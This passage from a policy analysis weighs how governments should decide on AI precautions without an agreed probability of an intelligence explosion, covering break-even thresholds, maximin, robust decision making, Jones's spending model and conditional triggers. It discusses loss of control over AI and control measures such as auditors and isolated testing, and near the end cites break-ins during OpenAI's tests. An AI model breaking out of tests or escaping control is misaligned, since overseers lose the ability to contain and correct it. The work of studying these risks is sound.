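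Cowen is right that a government can't choose a world without risk instead of AI, but his argument doesn't help it decide how fast to proceed or which precautions to take. If the long-run results of every course are equally unpredictable, there is no more reason to "take the plunge" than to proceed slowly. Cowen also expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is the kind of long-range prediction he says nobody can make.

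Some of the relevant questions are near-term. A reader's comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* notes that engineers can predict that a certain nuclear plant design might melt down, whatever they think about the long-run effects of nuclear power. Whether AI research will keep speeding up is a similar question, although engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands returns to AI research. Cowen supports research on keeping AI under control and has paid for some of it, so even a radical agnostic can think the subject deserves money now.

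### When the stakes do all the work

Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God is very unlikely to exist, because believers could gain an eternity of happiness and unbelievers risk an eternity in hell. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in some arguments about AI. If one outcome has a large enough value, it determines the result of an expected-value calculation, however small its probability.

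Ranking projects by the average number of lives they save is dangerous when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose a quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion then saves 1,000 lives on average, and ranks above a hospital that is certain to save 900. If somebody else describes a future with a thousand times as many people, her project ranks above the first one even if its effect on the risk is a hundred times smaller. Nobody can check a probability of one in a trillion, so the money goes to whoever describes the largest future population. The problem is worse if the future is given infinite value, because every project with any chance of helping then comes out equally good.

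An official is right to reject Pascal's wager, which uses enormous stakes to justify acting on a tiny probability. But a credence of several percent can justify action without that reasoning. Suppose a $10 billion programme would reduce the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, it would save 8 million lives on average, at $1,250 each. People already insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 5 percent in any year.

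For a singularity, the calculation also needs the probability that an intelligence explosion would cause human extinction. The reference classes and the growth model together put the chance of human-level AI followed by an intelligence explosion at 1 to 17 percent by 2100. If one explosion in ten would be fatal, the chance of extinction by this route is between 0.1 and 1.7 percent. Even the lowest figure corresponds to 8 million deaths on average, without counting future generations. The calculation should also include the possible benefits, so it may favour making an explosion safer over preventing it.

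One way to check whether the case for a policy is a form of Pascal's wager is to leave out everybody who hasn't been born yet. If the case then fails, it depended mostly on enormous stakes. Another is to look at how much difference the policy makes. A disaster may have a 5 percent chance, but if a small grant changes that by only one part in ten billion, the argument for the grant is still Pascalian. This objection doesn't apply to a government that can change the chance by a tenth of a percentage point.

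Narayanan and Kapoor also object to estimates of ordinary size. They point out that with billions of lives at risk, even a 1 percent chance would justify raising spending by orders of magnitude and considering whether to stop AI development. They think it would be very unwise to take such drastic steps on so little evidence. That worry is fair, but it is about whether the 1 percent is right, and acting on a correct estimate of that size would not be strange.

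### Does talk of the future crowd out the present?

AI already helps people run scams, spread hateful fake images and copy artists' work. Many critics think that politicians who discuss superhuman machines have less time for these problems, and that companies welcome the change of subject. This objection doesn't depend on the probability of a singularity, since even a real danger can distract people from a nearer one.

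Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Everyone then answered questions about how much various dangers worried them.

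The catastrophe headlines made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of one danger reduces fear of another. Participants were more concerned about present harms whichever headlines they had read.

But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines. They didn't test the effects of years of such coverage, and they didn't study legislators, whose time is limited. If a parliament has ten days a year for laws on technology and spends eight of them on superintelligence, it has only two left for fraud and discrimination, however much its members care about them. The headlines were also about disaster. People who read that a singularity will soon cure every disease might well care less about a biased hiring program, but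 the experiments didn't test this.

Huang makes a related complaint, reported by Scribner, that talk of doom could scare young people away from university because they fear there will be no jobs. That would be a harm, and an experiment on worry can't rule it out. It is a reason to be careful with numbers like Hinton's, and equally with exaggerated promises about AI, but it doesn't show that governments should ignore the prospect.

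Whether present and future needs conflict also depends on the policy. Requiring companies to report serious incidents helps scam victims now and would also give early warning of something worse. Research on how to control a superhuman machine does little for today's scam victims, so the critics have a point there. Their objection can justify spending less time and money on the singularity, but not ignoring it entirely.

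### Would it happen anyway?

The remaining objection assumes instead that an intelligence explosion may well be possible. If it is, the argument goes, it will happen once AI passes some threshold, and governments can at most delay it. If they halved the speed of progress, an explosion due in five years would arrive in ten. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Vinge argued in 1993 that no halt would last, because a country that forbids such machines merely ensures that somebody else gets them first. Safety research also couldn't keep up with an explosion once it had started. On this view, officials who argue about the probability are wasting their time, as they would be if another planet had a 10 percent chance of hitting the Earth and nobody could escape.

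Delay is worth more than this argument implies, though Vinge may be right about a complete halt. Halving the initial rate of progress would turn Chan and colleagues' 19 months into 38, which could decide whether precautions that take a year to set up are ready in time. Five more years before the threshold would be even more valuable if people used them well.

Even if an explosion is possible, policy might affect whether it happens as well as when. The returns parameter may depend on how many chips are available for experiments, which governments can influence. If the loop can sustain itself only with new chip factories, it also depends on land, electricity and permits.

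The probability of an event that governments can't prevent still matters if they can prepare for it. Cities in earthquake zones, for example, have stricter building codes. A finance ministry that gives a singularity a 10 percent chance by 2060 might avoid pension promises that only make sense if wages keep growing as they do now, and a university might reconsider a thirty-year plan.

The futility objection is strongest when it makes a separate claim, that ordinary progress could be just as disruptive as an intelligence explosion. In about three years, AI went from making mistakes with simple sums to solving problems that mathematicians could not, and few people would call that an intelligence explosion. If steady improvement continues, machines could become better than people at most things within a few decades. People would then face much the same questions about control, work and power,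 but with more time to answer them.

This claim is plausible, and it means a government shouldn't wait for forecasters to agree about the returns parameter before it deals with AI. AI seems to deserve at least as much attention if the change that worries people doesn't depend on an uncertain feedback loop. The probability of an explosion still affects how quickly an official has to act. If she expects steady progress, she can try a law, see what it does and amend it five years later. In an explosion like the one Chan and colleagues describe, she would have less than two years after AI took over the research, and probably no time for a second attempt.

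## How can a government decide without an agreed probability?

An official can often decide well without knowing the probability of an intelligence explosion. For many measures, she only needs to know whether it is above a certain level, and people who disagree widely about the probability may still agree on whether it is above that level. Some decision rules use no probabilities, but they have their own problems.

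### The break-even probability

Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion. An intelligence explosion would do $100 trillion of damage on average, and the programme would reduce the damage by 1 percent, or $1 trillion. If p is the probability of an explosion, the programme is worth its cost when

p > cost / (loss × share of loss avoided)

Here the threshold is $10 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 1 percent. The $100 trillion is an average, so it could mean that one explosion in ten costs $1,000 trillion and the others do no damage.

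Nielsen's widest range for the probability of the singularity was 0.2 to 73 percent. Within that range, everyone who puts the probability above 1 percent should support the programme, so they don't need to settle whose estimate is right. Only those who put it below 1 percent should oppose it. The table adds three other measures, also with invented figures.

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss avoided | Break-even probability |
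|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | $500 million | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Safety programme | $10 billion | 1% | 1% |
| Two-year slowdown | $5 trillion | 20% | 25% |
| Permanent halt | $80 trillion | 100% | 80% |

At every probability in Nielsen's range, the reporting rules are worth adopting and the halt is not. More accurate forecasts would mainly help a government decide whether to adopt the slowdown.

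An official might think there is a 20 percent chance that the right figure is 5 percent and an 80 percent chance that it is 0.2 percent. The weighted average is 1.16 percent, which is just enough to justify the programme.

The other inputs can matter as much as the probability. If the programme avoids only 0.1 percent of the loss, its threshold rises to 10 percent. The slowdown might delay new medicines and other benefits of an explosion. If that delay costs $10 trillion whenever an explosion happens, the slowdown saves a net $10 trillion instead of $20 trillion, and its threshold doubles to 50 percent.

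### Planning for the worst case

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If an explosion happens, doing nothing costs $100 trillion, the safety programme $99.01 trillion including its own cost, the slowdown $85 trillion and the halt $80 trillion. A government using maximin would therefore choose the halt, even if the chance of an explosion were one in a billion.

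This changes if precautions can fail. If a rival country builds the machines anyway, the halt costs $80 trillion on top of the $100 trillion loss. Even the cheap programme might fail, which would bring the total to $100.01 trillion, so doing nothing now has the least bad worst case. Any precaution that costs money and might achieve nothing has a worse worst case than inaction. The rule can therefore support either a halt or complete inaction, depending on which failures people think of.

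The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection to the precautionary principle, under which governments should prevent serious harm without waiting for scientific certainty. He argues that, taken strictly, the principle forbids every option, including precaution, because every option carries some risk. He still defends maximin for some catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided the precaution doesn't require sacrificing too much or create comparable dangers.

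The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, following John Rawls, sets out conditions for using the rule. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined ones.

Neither the programme nor the halt meets all of Gardiner's conditions. A rich country would care little about losing $10 billion, but the programme leaves 99 percent of the danger in place, so it doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum. The halt might prevent the catastrophe, but people care a great deal about the $80 trillion they would give up. A cheap measure that removed most of the danger would meet the conditions, but hardly anyone would oppose it anyway.

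In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should rule out some AI strategies before a country's leaders weigh their own citizens' interests in choosing among the rest. Leaders then don't have to compare extinction with a gain in exports. But every strategy carries some risk of catastrophe, so they would still need at least a rough probability to decide how much risk to accept.

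### Doing tolerably well in many futures

*Robust decision making* is a method for deep uncertainty, when people can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Lempert and Popper, who developed it at the research organisation RAND from the early 1990s, look for actions that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives whatever happens. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world.

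Analysts test a proposed policy by running a computer model thousands or millions of times, changing the assumptions each time. They look for assumptions shared by the runs in which the policy does badly. They can then redesign the policy to deal with those weaknesses and test it again.

A small version of this for the $10 billion programme needs only 27 runs. Let the probability of an explosion be 0.2, 5 or 50 percent, the loss $10 trillion, $100 trillion or $1,000 trillion, and the share of that loss the programme avoids 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. The programme is worth its cost in 17 of the 27 combinations. Of the ten where it is not, six have the lowest probability, six have the lowest share avoided, and three have both. Finding out whether the programme works could therefore be as useful as a better forecast, and it is probably easier. The government could spend $1 billion on trials first,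 and the rest only if they succeed.

The programme also passes the comparison with alternatives. The government wastes less than $10 billion where the programme fails, but refusing it where it would succeed can cost far more, up to an average of $50 trillion in the most extreme combination. However, that figure assumes a loss of $1,000 trillion, and adding still larger losses could make almost any programme look robust. Analysts have to judge which futures are plausible enough to include, and people who couldn't agree on a probability may also disagree about that.

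Several recent proposals apply this approach to AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making because a policy built on a single set of assumptions produces no action if people can't agree on the assumptions, and fails if they agree but the future turns out differently. The paper also finds that AI companies' safety policies are strong at controlling what one company releases but weak at adapting to events across the industry. A forum post, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, suggests that policy groups share a software model and test their plans against thousands of scenarios.

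*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) advises the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. The strategy would make the country's AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race to general AI. This advice doesn't depend on a date or probability for an intelligence explosion, but it assumes that the country can withstand whatever happens. It would be little help if an explosion gave one state or company an overwhelming advantage within months.

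### When waiting pays

A government can also wait for more evidence. Suppose an official's credence is 5 percent, and she expects evidence from the next three years to move it to either 14 percent or 0.5 percent. These average 5 percent only if she gives the rise to 14 percent a one-in-three chance. If she buys the $10 billion programme today, her expected gain is 5 percent of $1 trillion, minus the cost, or $40 billion. If she waits, she will buy it only if her credence rises to 14 percent. Its expected gain would then be $130 billion, so the expected gain from waiting is one third of that, or $43.3 billion.

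Waiting looks slightly better because she will probably save $10 billion on a programme she turns out not to need. But this assumes the programme will still work in three years.

| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Buy now | $40 billion |
| Wait, with no chance of being too late | $43.3 billion |
| Wait, with a 10% chance of being too late | $39 billion |
| Spend $1 billion on preparations, then decide | $42.3 billion |

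Waiting is better only if the chance of missing the opportunity is below about 8 percent. She is most likely to be too late in the futures where the warning signs appear, which are also the ones where she needs the programme. If the whole 10 percent chance of being late falls in those futures, waiting is worth only about $30 billion.

The last row assumes that $1 billion spent on staff, legal powers and technical preparation removes the danger of being late. Winter and Bullock recommend this approach in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary, because building it takes years. The first steps would include reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of new models and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect these steps to place a negligible burden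 on companies, with taxpayers covering most of the cost.

They go too far in writing that virtually anything a government can do to improve the odds even marginally will be worth its cost. Even if an explosion were certain, a $10 billion programme that reduced a $100 trillion loss by 0.001 percent would save only $1 billion.

Waiting for more evidence also has no value unless that evidence could change the decision. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off, and that new data might not settle the matter because the two sides had different assumptions about how AI research works. The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that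 governments should start preparing. Their agreement is a stronger case for preparation than a high median forecast would be, because it doesn't depend on who is right about the probability.

### Eight percent of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies ordinary cost-benefit analysis to extinction from AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average annual income. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

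In Jones's model, the ideal ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

For a rough estimate, he assumes raising safety spending by 1 percent lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01 percent of its value, so the effectiveness is 0.01. He puts the risk at 1 percent and values the average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption. The product of these three numbers is 1.8 percent, so the country should spend about that share of its national income on safety.

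His full model gives spending of 15.8 percent of income every year for ten years. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's national income would remove half of that removable part. The ten years of spending would lower the risk only from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The spending figure is much higher than 1.8 percent mainly because the full model assumes that spending works far better, and nobody has good data on how well it works.

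Jones then ran the model 10 million times, varying the risk between 0 and 2 percent, along with how well spending works, the value of life and the time available. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of income a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs. This happens when the risk is low, spending achieves little, or both. With his standard values for everything else, his rule of thumb gives zero spending when the risk is below about 0.33 percent.

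The reference classes and growth models gave a risk of extinction through an intelligence explosion of between 0.1 and 1.7 percent by 2100, if one explosion in ten is fatal. Even if all of that risk fell within the next ten years, optimal spending in Jones's model would range from nothing at the lowest risk to more than 15 percent of national income at the highest. The probability therefore still matters, but his estimates show that a risk of 1 percent could justify very large spending even without counting future generations. Jones says in an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school that he can't give the exact right number.

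In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes in general. They add that arguments based on the value of the far future would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government can't ask for.

### Deciding in advance what would count as evidence

The International AI Safety Report calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on weak evidence may be useless or harmful, but a government that waits for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

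Researchers disagree about how much evidence to require before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor want an evidence-based approach in which policymaking responds faster to new findings, and they reject restrictions that only a high estimate of the risk would justify. Winter and Bullock reply in effect that by the time the risks are unmistakable, the best opportunity for a proportionate response will probably have passed. A high standard of evidence also favours inaction when the companies hold most of the evidence and don't have to share it. But both sides can support collecting more evidence, and *Radical Optionality* begins with that.

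A *conditional trigger* is a rule that takes effect only when somebody observes a specified event. For example, a parliament could pass a law now that slows AI research for two years if outside auditors confirm that its pace has doubled again without a matching rise in researchers or computing power. In an earlier example, such a doubling raised a forecaster's credence in an explosion from 25 to 73 percent. The slowdown's benefits outweigh its downsides when that credence is above 25 percent, so she should support the law.

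A sceptic who starts at 2 percent would reach only 14 percent after the same doubling, so she should oppose a law with that trigger. A second, independent sign of equal strength would bring her to 57 percent. If the law required both signs, she could vote for it today, believing it would probably never take effect.

Triggers work only if someone can measure the event in time. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should restrain AI before it can automate AI research, but concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that research on how AI could cause a disaster is at an early stage. The public learned of the last bend in Anthropic's scores 13 months late. A delay that long would use up most of the 19 months in the growth model's central case. Companies might also avoid a trigger by changing how they report their results.

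### Which measures need the probability?

In the full paper that GovAI summarized, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking.

Their first proposal is standardised reporting to governments and outside auditors. Companies would disclose how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending breakdown would help economists estimate the returns parameter. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies could report the most sensitive figures confidentially, with governments publishing only industry totals. It recommends combining several measures because none is reliable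 alone. For example, it would be worrying if companies relied more on AI for important decisions while finding more faults in its work.

The Chan paper also suggests placing independent auditors inside some AI companies, as American regulators already do at nuclear power stations. Governments could require companies to test automated AI researchers on isolated networks, limit how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres. They could also write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international conflict or a loss of control over AI, and rehearse some of them in war games.

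In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that governments should adopt policies that fit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Without that condition, a government could meet the standard with policies that do nothing about the danger.

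Their test fits into the break-even formula if we subtract a policy's other benefits from its cost. Suppose the $10 billion programme also prevents $8 billion of ordinary cybercrime. Its net cost is then $2 billion, and its threshold falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the bottom of Nielsen's range. If the other benefits reach $10 billion, the threshold is zero and the programme passes the test. But the test is too strict to apply to every policy, because it would rule out fire insurance, which isn't worth buying if the chance of a fire is negligible.

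The table gives a rough ranking of the main proposals by how much the decision depends on the probability of an explosion.

| Measure | Result if no explosion comes | Importance of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules and whistleblower protection | Better information about today's AI | Very small |
| Emergency plans and war games | Better preparation for other crises | Small |
| Auditors inside companies and isolated testing | Fewer security incidents, but some delay and expense | Moderate |
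| Safety spending on the scale Jones considers | Probably a great deal of waste | Large |
| Limits on the pace of AI, or a halt | Delayed medicines and lost income | Decisive |

A government can start on the first two rows without waiting for forecasters to agree. The break-ins during OpenAI's tests support acting on the third, because they are evidence of a present problem. For the last row, a government could prepare the powers now but allow their use only after a trigger. But even unused powers carry some danger. The Chan paper warns that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours. A law could reduce that danger by requiring independent auditors to confirm that the trigger has occurred, applying the same limits to every company, and making the powers expire after a fixed period.
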